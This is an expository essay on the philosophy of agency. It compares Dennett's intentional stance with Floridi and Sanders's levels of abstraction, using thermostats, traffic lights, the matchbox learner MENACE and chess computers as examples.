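# Levels of abstraction and the intentional stance as ways of ascribing agency

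## The question of when to call a system an agent

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a boiler on or off to keep the room near a chosen setting. Philosophers use it as a test case for when to call something an agent, meaning a thing that acts rather than one in which events merely happen. The same question arises for animals, companies, robots and computer programs, and two answers have been widely influential. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, held from 1971 onwards that a system is an agent if treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders held in 2004 that whether a system is an agent depends on which of its features an observer considers, and that an agent needs no mental states.

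An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. Two people can agree on every detail of this mechanism and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent, because they lack a criterion for agency. Observing its behavior helps only a little more. The thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, which looks like the pursuit of a goal, but a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and few people would call the marble an agent. Asking whether the thermostat has a mind does not help either, unless one already has a test for minds that works on things other than oneself.

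Ascribing agency means judging that a system is an agent, by whatever criteria an account sets. People can make this judgement without being justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, research from the late 1990s showed that people do attribute responsibility to computers, though an inclination to blame a computer does not justify the blame. Similarly, people talk about thermostats as if they acted, but this does not show that thermostats are agents. A theory of agency has to state the conditions under which such talk is justified.

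### States, agents and patients

Both accounts deal with systems that change. A system's state is the combination of values that its properties have at one moment, and it changes when at least one of those values changes. Suppose someone describes the thermostat by two properties: the reading, in whole degrees from 5 to 30, and the position of the switch, open or closed. The reading can take 26 values and the switch two, so the description allows 52 states. A working thermostat never enters some of them. With the dial at 20, for example, the switch does not stay closed at 28 degrees. If the reading is removed from the description, the device stays the same, but only two states remain. The switch still moves after a fall in the reading, but nothing in the description now accounts for that movement.

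In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that starts a change or produces an effect, and a patient is anything that undergoes one. The thermostat is a patient when the cooling air bends its strip and an agent when its contact fires the boiler. But an earthquake is also an agent in this sense. Floridi starts from this definition in a 2014 chapter restating the account and concludes that it is too broad. He and Sanders therefore add three criteria: interactivity (exchanging effects with the environment), autonomy (changing state without a direct stimulus) and adaptability (changing through experience one's own transition rules, which determine how one passes from one state to the next).

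In ethics, a moral agent is an entity that can be a source of morally good or evil action, and a moral patient is an entity that can receive such action. Accounts differ on what else a moral agent needs. The two classes could coincide, either could contain the other, they could partly overlap, or they could have no members in common. Floridi regards only two of these five arrangements as serious options. Kant and many Christian ethicists take the classes to coincide. Philosophers who think that one can wrong an animal, but that an animal can do no moral wrong, place all moral agents inside a larger class of moral patients. The other three arrangements each require a moral agent that nothing could harm or benefit, like a god who affects the world but is never affected by it.

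### Realism and instrumentalism

A description can work well without being true. Navigators find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, though no such sphere exists. A realist about a description holds that it is true or false of its subject whether or not anybody uses it. An instrumentalist treats the description as a tool and asks only how well it works. The same person can take different positions on different descriptions, such as realism about the tides and instrumentalism about the sphere of stars.

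Realists about agency hold that whether a system is an agent is a fact about the system, and not only about how someone describes it. Instrumentalists would say that calling a thermostat an agent is useful for some purposes and not for others, and that there is nothing further to find out about whether it is one.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, draws a similar contrast for beliefs. On a realist view, asking whether a woman believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether she has a particular virus. There is an internal fact of the matter, and outsiders can make better or worse guesses at it. On the opposite view, which he calls interpretationism, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett declines to choose between them. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can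 discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy and confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy works. It is not obvious that one can hold both claims, and much of the later argument about his position is about whether one can.

### Dennett's purpose

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, wanted to connect two ways of talking. People explain everyday behaviour by beliefs and goals, game theorists assume players who want to win, and biologists speak of signals in the nerves, but physics has no such vocabulary. To connect them, he used the concept of an intentional system, a system whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess-playing computer. The best chess programs of the time were already too complex for their designers to predict their moves from the program, so an opponent did better to work out the most rational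 move and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, to distinguish it from prediction by physical make-up (the physical stance) and by design (the design stance).

Dennett's larger aim was to explain intelligence. A scientist who calls a nerve impulse a message has assumed that something in the brain is clever enough to read it. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, which the scientist repays by explaining the reader through mechanisms that need no cleverness of their own. An explanation can therefore legitimately use talk of beliefs and desires along the way, but it should not end there. Dennett also wanted the concept of an intentional system to be easy to apply, so he kept it separate from consciousness, morality and what a system is made of. He argued that it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether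 it can really think.

In 1971 Dennett's definition left open whether intentional systems really have beliefs, and he called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by Stephen Stich, a philosopher and critic of Dennett, quotes another passage in which Dennett says that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires. This sounds like instrumentalism. Ten years later, *True Believers* used bolder wording, calling any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a later online summary of the chapter, Dennett considered it the "flagship expression" of his position.

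In that essay, Dennett writes that the thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. He similarly writes that clams believe there is danger about, apple trees are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and lightning wants the best way to ground. If the intentional strategy works to some degree even on lightning, then working to some degree cannot be enough to make a system an agent.

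*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a further requirement, that ascribing beliefs and desires should capture something a physical explanation would miss. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food identifies something the episodes have in common. A thermostat does poorly by this standard. One can say that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65, but the same mechanism produces every such episode, and describing the bending strip already explains them all.

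### Floridi and Sanders's purpose

Floridi and Sanders came to agency from computer ethics, the study of the moral problems that computing raises. In *Artificial Evil* (2001), they argued that artificial agents can both do evil and suffer it, even where no sentient creature is involved. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they focused on doing evil rather than suffering it, and argued that there is room for moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, a position they called "mind-less morality".

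Floridi and Sanders had a theoretical motive, which was an imbalance Floridi saw in ethics. Since the 1960s environmental ethics had greatly enlarged the class of moral patients, but the class of moral agents had hardly grown. Companies and governments had been added, but only as collections of human beings. The practical motive was the difficulty of finding anyone to answer for what software does. Teams write it, often with components of uncertain origin, managers make decisions that matter as much as the programmers' own, and programs interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Computer ethicists already called part of this difficulty "the problem of many hands" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Floridi proposes that the program itself can be the source of the harm, and treats the question of who deserves blame separately. The proposal quickly attracted attention. Johnson and Miller (2008),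 in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, called the 2004 paper seminal and credited it with catalysing attention to the moral status of computer systems.

Floridi and Sanders used observables to define agency without reference to minds. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. One example is the thermostat's reading, in whole degrees from 5 to 30. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables used to describe a system. On their account, whether a thing is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, so the question makes sense only once someone has specified one.

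### Where the accounts meet and part

Neither account requires an observer to look for a hidden mind. Dennett points out that an opponent will make the same predictions about a chess computer whether they speak of its beliefs or its information store. Floridi objects that a test for intentional states presupposes privileged access to them, which an observer may not have. Both accounts also make the answer depend on how the system is described. Dennett holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior, while Floridi and Sanders hold that a thing is an agent only at a given level of abstraction.

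The two accounts are only partly alike. Dennett's description consists of beliefs and desires and is justified by its success in prediction, whereas Floridi and Sanders's need not include anything mental and must be chosen before the observer judges whether the system is an agent. They also use the word "agent" differently. Floridi and Sanders characterise agents directly, while Dennett defines intentional systems and uses "rational agent" for what the predictor treats the system as being. It is reasonable to read Dennett as explaining when to ascribe agency, since his instructions begin with the decision to treat the object as a rational agent, but this reading goes a step beyond his definition.

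Dennett and Floridi classify thermostats differently, though neither is mistaken about how thermostats work. Dennett counts a thermostat as an intentional system, though only at the modest end of his list. Floridi considers a hospital thermostat that monitors both the temperature and the patients' well-being and controls the heating accordingly. He argues that it is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive, and so is not an agent at that level of abstraction.

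In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi (2008) reports that he and Sanders were "forced to develop" their method when they ran into the problem of defining agents, whether natural, human or artificial. He applied it to the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of science and other fields only afterwards. The method was developed to deal with agency, so a failure there would count against it more than a failure elsewhere. Floridi also names Dennett's 1971 article among the earliest defences of analysis by levels, and holds that Dennett's three stances are easy to recast as three levels of abstraction, with relations that keep their descriptions consistent. If he is right, the disagreement over the thermostat may be about which observables to choose. Otherwise, predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires involves something that no list of observables captures.

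The two accounts leave three questions open, about realism, evidence and moral agency. The first is whether a system's agency is a fact about the system or only about how someone describes it. Both accounts make the answer depend on a description, yet Dennett calls belief objective, and Floridi insists that levels of abstraction can be ranked and that it is a mistake to think anything goes. The second is what counts as evidence of agency. Dennett relies on a record of successful predictions, while Floridi and Sanders rely on how the system changes, as measured by the chosen observables. The same behaviour might satisfy one test and fail the other.

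Before 2004, Dennett's ideas had already entered the debate over whether an artificial system can be a moral agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel used a modified version of Dennett's intentional system in 1985 to argue that computers could be responsible for their decisions, and in 1997 Dennett himself treated HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a candidate for blame. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn had argued in reply to this view in 1992 that computers lack the intentionality that responsibility requires. Floridi and Sanders accept that it makes no sense to blame a machine, but they still count some machines as moral agents.

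## How levels of abstraction pick out an agent

Floridi and Sanders took much of their approach from formal methods, the part of computer science that describes programs mathematically so that engineers can check how they will behave. An observer first fixes some variables, then states how their values can combine and change, and only then asks whether the thing described is an agent. Alan Turing treated intelligence similarly in 1950. He fixed a setting, a typed conversation, and specified what a machine would have to achieve in it, rather than defining thinking. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) compare this with the driving test, which society relies on instead of defining an acceptable driver by eyesight and reaction times. Floridi thinks agency needs similar treatment because repeated attempts to define it outright have not settled what counts as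 an agent.

### From variables to behaviour

The procedure starts with a typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it may take (its type). A typed variable describes nothing until the analyst states which feature of the system it represents, which makes it an observable. In Floridi's example, Peter and Ann each introduce a variable h that ranges over the rational numbers, but Peter uses it for a person's height in feet and Ann uses it for height in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, since h takes different values when they measure the same person. The feature a variable represents need not be something anyone can measure or perceive, and an analyst may introduce it purely for the sake of the analysis.

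Floridi's main example is a traffic light. In Rome, an observer can describe it with one observable, colour, whose type is {red, amber, green}. In Oxford, the type needs a fourth value, because British lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle. Both descriptions leave out the brightness of the lamp, its height above the road and how long the current colour has been showing. A driver can do without these details, but someone building a traffic light would want a different observable, such as the wavelength of the light.

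The observer then collects the chosen observables into a level of abstraction, whose types usually allow combinations of values that never occur in the system. If four lights at a junction each have three possible colours, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, including the one in which all four are green. Floridi therefore defines the behaviour of a system at a given level as a predicate, a condition on the observables that is true for some combinations of values and false for the rest. For the junction, an engineer might require that at least one of the two roads shows red in both directions, which is true of only 17 of the 81 combinations.

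For the level that records wavelength, the predicate lists the permitted bands. With rough limits in nanometres, it might read:

(620 ≤ wl ≤ 750) or (585 ≤ wl ≤ 600) or (495 ≤ wl ≤ 570)

The colour is red exactly when the wavelength falls in the first band, and amber and green correspond to the other two. Such relations connect levels into a gradient of abstraction. Floridi remarks that predicates do for systems with separate, countable states what differential equations have long done for smoothly varying ones. Small changes in a smooth quantity usually have small effects, but a single discrete step, such as a light going from red to green, can completely change what happens at the junction.

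### States and transitions

The predicate for a single light specifies which colours it can show, but not their order. To capture order, Floridi and Sanders treat the system as a transition system, which consists of a non-empty set of states and a family of transitions between them. The light in Rome has three states, with transitions from green to amber, amber to red, and red back to green. Each state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at this level.

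A traffic light that is deterministic at one level of abstraction need not be deterministic at others. Suppose an observer in Oxford records, at each step of the cycle, only whether the red lamp is lit. The record repeats the sequence off, off, on, on. An observer who sees "off" cannot tell from that reading alone whether "off" or "on" will follow, although the light itself is regular. Floridi makes the point with a form of chess in which the spectator sees only which column each piece stands on. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay where it is, and captures seem to happen at random. A second spectator who sees only the rows has the same difficulty, but the whole game can be reconstructed from the two records together.

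Floridi calls a transition external if it takes input from the environment or sends output to it, and internal otherwise. This distinction also depends on the level of abstraction. If a pedestrian presses a button and the light turns red, the change is external for an observer who records the button and internal for one who does not. In Floridi's example, the observables include a car's speed but not its accelerator or petrol consumption, so accelerating to 60 miles per hour is an internal transition at that level.

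### From the earthquake to the three criteria

Any acceptable account of agency has to count human beings as agents, so Floridi starts with a human being called Jan and asks how much an observer has to record about Jan to classify Jan as an agent. At the first level, the observer records only whether a system starts a change or produces an effect, which is all the broad definition of an agent requires. An earthquake also meets this definition, so this level is too abstract. The second level adds observables that show whether a system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

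These criteria can be stated more exactly in terms of transitions. An interactive system has external transitions, and an autonomous one has internal transitions and therefore at least two states. In an adaptable system, interactions can change the transition rules themselves. The earthquake presumably isn't adaptable, since nothing it interacts with changes its transition rules. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines interactivity more narrowly, as "response to stimulus by change of state", which would exclude a device that only sends signals out. Under Floridi's fuller wording, either input or output is enough, and even two bodies that attract each other by gravity count as interacting.

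Floridi gives fairly little argument for choosing these three criteria. He appeals to earlier work on artificial agents and says that the right level is "probably" one that includes them, and the 2004 abstract calls them guidelines. Floridi deliberately leaves out goals. He thinks goal-directed behaviour could be added and that machines would satisfy that condition too, but that omitting it makes groups and organisations easier to analyse.

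An observer has to judge interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from the observables alone. A rock absorbs sunlight by day, gives off heat at night and erodes over centuries, so it is interactive at a level that includes such changes. Floridi and Sanders hold that it is not interactive for someone who looks at it for ten seconds with the naked eye from ten metres away. Floridi also compares a range of things as they would appear to a video camera over 30 seconds. He finds examples for seven of the eight possible combinations of the criteria, but he finds it difficult to conceive of the eighth at that level, which would be something that adapts but is neither interactive nor autonomous.

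### MENACE at three levels

The most detailed example is MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine made of matchboxes that plays noughts and crosses. Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, devised it in the early 1960s to study learning by trial and error.

As Michie explains in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), the machine plays first and has one box for every position it can face, with rotations and reflections of a position sharing a box. Michie counts 287 boxes, while *Menace*, an article about the machine in the magazine Chalkdust, gives 304. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each square the machine could play. To get a move, a human operator takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forwards. The colour of the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determines the move.

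If MENACE loses, the operator removes the bead that came out of each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the chosen colour to each of these boxes, and after a win, the operator adds three.

The box for the opening move starts with four white beads for a corner, four lilac for the middle of a side and four gold for the centre. MENACE therefore opens in a corner with probability 4/12 (33%). If it does so and loses, one white bead is removed. The probability of a corner opening in the next game then falls to 3/11 (27%), while that of each other opening rises to 4/11 (36%). A draw would instead have raised the probability of a corner opening to 5/13 (38%), and a win to 7/15 (47%).

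Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads of each colour, so a loss affects them more. A box for the machine's fourth move might contain three beads, one for each empty square. One loss then reduces the chosen move's probability from one third to zero. Michie wanted this effect because later moves probably contribute more to the result.

Floridi describes MENACE at three levels. At the single-game level, the observer records the board at each turn and the result, but not the contents of the boxes. MENACE is interactive because it takes the opponent's moves as input and produces its own moves as output. Floridi also counts it as autonomous, because the board does not determine which move it will make. But an observer of a single game cannot tell how the machine chooses, or whether it would choose differently another time, so at this level MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

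At the tournament level, the observer records the same things over a long series of games. If corner openings keep losing, they become rarer, and the observer can detect the trend with ordinary statistics. An observer who knows nothing about beads can describe this only as a change in the rule by which MENACE chooses its moves. MENACE is therefore adaptable, and an agent. The series has to be long because one loss lowers the probability of a corner opening by only six percentage points, and because every game alters the boxes, so the observer can never sample one fixed rule repeatedly.

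At the system level, the observer sees the boxes and the operator's instructions as well. The bead counts are now part of the machine's state, and the rule for choosing a move is:

probability of a move = beads of that move's colour in the box ÷ all beads in the box

This rule is the same in the first game and in the thousandth. Only the numbers that go into it change, in a fixed way after each result. According to Floridi, MENACE is still interactive and autonomous at this level but not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

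These verdicts do not depend on how well the machine learns, because adaptability requires only that it change its rules through experience. Floridi writes that after enough games MENACE can no longer lose. But when Michie simulated a similar learner on a computer and set it against an opponent that played at random, neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie thought that the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong, so that a few results changed the program's play too much and later games never fully corrected it.

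Floridi treats MENACE as representative of machine learning in general. Someone who uses an email filter sees which messages arrive and which ones the filter removes, and over time sees it learn their preferences. At that level the filter is an agent. Someone who reads its code sees a program following fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders associate the first view with commercial software and the second with open-source software. Floridi holds that the first is appropriate for most current programs because their users have no access to the code. This choice could be criticized as arbitrary. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* draws a similar line between the user's view and the designer's. It considers agents controlled by tables, some modifiable and some not, and argues that someone with the designer's view can distinguish an artificial agent from a human one if the table is unmodifiable.

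### Problems with the verdicts

Floridi calls MENACE autonomous because the same board can lead it to make different moves. This reason does not fit his definition of autonomy well. He defines autonomy as changing state without a direct stimulus, but after the opening, every move MENACE makes is a reply to its opponent. A thermostat with a loose connection could also respond differently to the same temperature, sometimes firing the boiler at 18 degrees and sometimes not.

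Adaptability raises a deeper difficulty. When Floridi introduces the criteria, he notes that adaptability may follow from the other two if a system's transition rules are stored in its internal state and the observer can see them there. MENACE with its boxes open seems to be such a system, yet he denies that it is adaptable. He relies on a stricter principle, that a program does not adapt if the observer sees that its transition rule is a consequence of its state. On this principle, a system can count as adaptable only if something is hidden from the observer. If the observables included everything in Jan's brain that affects what Jan learns, and fixed laws governed how it all changed, Jan would not be an agent at that level either.

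Floridi's second example, SmartPaint, counts as an agent at only one of three levels of abstraction. The paint behaves like normal paint until the structure beneath it vibrates in a way that may lead to fractures. Its electrical properties then change, and measuring them shows that the structure needs maintenance. If the observer records only the electrical properties, they seem to change by themselves, so the paint is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the level also includes data about the structure over time, Floridi counts the paint as an agent. If it also includes a model of how the paint works, the changes turn out to follow directly from the input, and the paint is no longer an agent.

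SmartPaint is probably never an agent by Floridi's own definitions. He gives the middle verdict because the paint "adapts its state" to the data, but any interactive system changes its state in response to input. To be adaptable, the paint would have to respond differently to the same vibration later because of what had happened in between. The middle verdict also conflicts with what he says about a thermostat that changes colour with its surroundings. He calls the device autonomous if the observer records only the colour, but interactive and *not* autonomous if the surroundings are recorded as input. By the same reasoning, the paint should stop being autonomous once the observer records the vibrations as input.

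The pendulum raises a similar problem. According to Floridi and Sanders, it appears autonomous, but neither interactive nor adaptive, at a level that leaves out gravity and air resistance. They write that including air resistance makes it adaptive and including its whistling sound makes it interactive. If it remains autonomous when both are included, a whistling pendulum is an agent. Revealing a hidden cause also makes the pendulum adaptive, even though revealing the beads made MENACE no longer adaptive. A stricter reading of the criteria, on which only a change in the rules counts as adaptation, would exclude the pendulum and the paint but still admit MENACE at the tournament level. This reading seems better, even though it gives up two of the published examples.

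In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca raises a different objection, that something can meet all three criteria and still not be an agent. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its arms. When the animal fetches an object, the arm itself determines where to bend, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. The arm's suckers respond to touch and chemicals, and the arm stores movement patterns that it probably acquired through repeated contact with the environment. On this evidence, the arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. But Figà-Talamanca argues that its behaviour makes sense only in relation to the whole octopus, so the octopus is the agent. Similarly, he thinks we can interpret an AI system's behaviour as agency only in relation to the people who interact with it or the wider organisation of people and technology in which it operates.

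Floridi could reply that the arm is an agent at a level that describes the arm, and the octopus is an agent at a level that describes the octopus. He already accepts that a company can be an agent although its employees are agents too. The objection therefore works only if agency belongs to the whole and not also to the part, and the three criteria don't support that premise. Still, the procedure has a gap, because a level of abstraction is a set of observables *of a system*, and the definitions don't determine where one system ends and the next begins. Someone has to decide whether to study the arm or the whole octopus before choosing observables.

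### Specifying a level

In 2014, the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen asked whether it is clear what a level of abstraction is and how to specify one. He proposed annotating each level with notes, outside its formal definition, that specify the perspective an observer should take towards it.

Floridi's examples suggest why annotations might be useful. The single-game and tournament levels record the same features, boards and results, and differ only in how long the observer watches. The formal definitions can accommodate this difference because an observable can have a complicated value. Floridi treats the ageing of a wine as a single observable that assigns a quality to each year, and one could similarly treat a whole series of games as the value of one observable. But he states some conditions, such as the 30 seconds of video and the ten metres between observer and rock, only in the accompanying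 prose, though changing either could change the verdict. An annotation would make these conditions an official part of the description.

Van Leeuwen also applied his extended method to abstract machines, which are idealised models of computers, and found an example with an unbounded number of levels. Floridi's definition of a gradient of abstraction allows only finitely many. Floridi had noted that infinite sets of levels are useful for analogue systems, but had set them aside. In *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing*, Gobbo and Benini restated levels in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them.

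Floridi's guidance is mostly about comparing levels. He holds that people choose a level for a purpose, and that one can rank sets of levels by how informative, coherent, elegant and explanatory the resulting models are, and by how well they agree with the data. An observer who compared the tournament level with the system level for MENACE might not find the same one better by every standard. The tournament level, at which MENACE is an agent, is simpler, but the system level is more informative and explains why the machine's play improves.

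## How the intentional stance picks out an agent

Floridi and Sanders ask an observer to choose variables first and then judge whether the system is an agent. Dennett's observer starts by treating the system as a rational agent and learns whether this was worth doing from the success or failure of the predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett's observer first works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then does the same for its desires. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

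In an example from Dennett's 1971 article, a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and some cheese at a hole on its right. It ought to believe that both are there because it can see them, and it ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat because it needs to eat and stay alive. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's brain or how mice behave in mazes can therefore predict that it will go right. Here "ought" refers to what a well-designed creature in the mouse's position would believe and want, not to a moral duty. Dennett thinks observers can rely on this standard because natural selection favours animals that respond appropriately to their surroundings.

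### Filling in the beliefs and desires

Dennett's main rule for ascribing beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but normally has no interest in it, so the observer ascribes no belief about it. The rule also makes some claims of ignorance hard to believe, such as a man's claim that he thought a gun was empty after he watched someone load it.

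The rule attributes only true beliefs, but people also have false ones. Dennett holds that attributing a false belief requires a special story, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guesses that the rule covers more than 90% of a person's beliefs, though he doubts anyone could count them.

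The observer starts by ascribing a few basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them. Speech lets the observer ascribe much more specific desires. Nobody could tell from a silent diner's behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But speech can also make desires seem more definite than they are. In one of Dennett's examples, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many, as if the customer wanted a particular number.

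The observer starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as it makes mistakes. When a prediction fails, people usually revise the information or goals they ascribed before they question the system's rationality. They may suppose, for example, that a person who did not respond as expected did not hear or does not know English. This makes the procedure flexible, arguably too flexible, because beliefs and desires lead to predictions only in combination. A man who stands under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. If he walks out into the rain, the observer can keep either the ascribed belief or the ascribed desire by changing the other. Dennett accepts this circularity but thinks that three things limit it: the system's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed.

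### One chess computer and three stances

The physical and design stances require fewer assumptions about the system but more knowledge of it. Suppose a player leaves a knight where a chess computer could take it, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. The player wants to know whether the computer will take the knight.

A player who takes the physical stance would need to know the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of physics to trace her input through the circuits to the reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People use the physical stance on computers mainly when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that an unplugged machine will not respond. It is normally the only stance from which they can predict a malfunction.

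To predict the computer's reply from the design stance, the player needs its program. She assumes that each part does its job, and she follows the instructions to work out the exact reply, even if it is a blunder. If the program looks only two moves ahead and taking the knight loses the rook on the fourth move, she will correctly predict that the computer takes the knight. Her prediction fails if a component burns out. For the best chess programs, the calculation is also too complex to be practical.

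To take the intentional stance, the player needs to know only the rules and the position, and to assume that the computer has this information and aims to win. Taking the knight is a bad move, so she predicts that the computer will not take it. She assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is as good as possible. Her prediction can therefore fail because a component has burnt out or because the program, though working exactly as its designers intended, is short-sighted. Dennett sees no inconsistency in taking the intentional stance toward a machine as its opponent, the design stance toward the same machine as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman.

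The intentional stance doesn't yield a definite prediction when several moves are equally good, and its predictions are poor when the machine plays better than the person using it. In 1996, the IBM computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue captured a stray pawn. Dennett writes in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996) that neither its chief designer nor the grandmasters watching would have dared to consider this. They could explain the capture afterwards by saying Deep Blue had worked out that it had time, but they would not have predicted it.

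Dennett defends the stance by arguing that less specific predictions are still valuable. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, so the stance rules out most moves even when it does not single out one. Observers cannot predict every purchase a stock trader will make, but they may be confident that she will not buy shares in utilities today. An amateur playing a much stronger chess program cannot predict its next move, but he can safely predict that it will win.

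The boundaries between the stances are less clear than the chess example suggests. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a chip. A clockmaker might predict the same thing from the gears. Dennett counts both as uses of the design stance, at different levels of abstraction. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), John McCarthy separated them. He kept the term "design stance" for understanding a thing through its parts and proposed a fourth, "functional" stance for asking only what it does.

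### Why prediction alone lets in too much

If successful prediction were enough to make something an intentional system, almost everything would be one. Dennett raises this problem using the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. If we treat the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay where it is. This prediction is correct, and more reliable than any that a chess player makes about an opponent.

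McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the problem is general. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs over time. To ascribe beliefs and a goal to the system, an observer specifies an imaginary environment (the world as the system supposedly believes it to be) and what counts as success in it. The ascription is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once.

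Every system has at least one permissible ascription. For example, any behaviour is optimal in an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does. McGregor and colleagues also show that for any deterministic system there is an environment in which its actual behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour, because a single departure from it permanently removes all chance of success. The observer then in effect attributes to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an ascription would ever help to explain a real agent, but their framework does not yet include a way to rank ascriptions by quality.

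Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. If someone pushed it into the corridor, he would have to change those beliefs to match its new location. Dennett's full definition also requires that the stance predict a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". Predictions about the lectern are reliable but hardly voluminous, since the observer only ever predicts that it will do nothing.

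A light switch is a harder case, because its behaviour varies. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) proposed writing software by describing the components of a system in terms of their beliefs, capabilities and commitments. Shoham accepted that one can coherently describe anything this way. For instance, we can treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description gives correct predictions for both positions of the switch, and nobody has to adjust the ascribed beliefs afterwards. Shoham objected that the description "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply without beliefs.

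To justify a mental term, Shoham requires a precise theory of what the term means that roughly matches common sense, a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory does real work in analysing or designing the machine. His example of success is a network of processors that exchange messages. Engineers reason that one processor will hold back a message because it knows that another does not yet know that the network is working again. They can define this knowledge exactly:

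a processor knows p = p is true in every possible state of the whole network in which that processor's own state is the same as it is now

One could replace each use of "knows" with the longer phrase, but proofs about the network would become hard to follow. For the light switch, the mental description is the longer one.

Dennett's reply to the lectern example is therefore partly about how much information and calculation a prediction requires. He imagines a contest between a human being and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with his boss. Using only her side of the call and some assumptions about what people want, the human being predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the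 same prediction, but has to calculate such things as the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away.

How much effort the intentional stance saves depends on the observer. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and the Martian could predict the engineer the same way. Dennett finds it intolerable that a creature should count as a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact, and that the Martian would miss real patterns in human behaviour by refusing to use it. On this answer, humans still count as believers even if the Martian can predict them without the stance, but it remains unclear how much effort the stance must save before a system counts as an agent.

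### A thermostat with more senses

Dennett distinguishes thermostats from people by how specific their beliefs are. He grants a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then argues that these beliefs have much less content than such descriptions suggest. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it believes that something, A, is too F, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because it is connected to that boiler.

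Suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that the occupants can tell it how cold they are. They add enough geography for it to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the machine more complex internally, because its states must combine with many others to produce conclusions and actions. Each also reduces the number of other jobs the machine could do, so that nobody could use this thermostat to control a train, for example.

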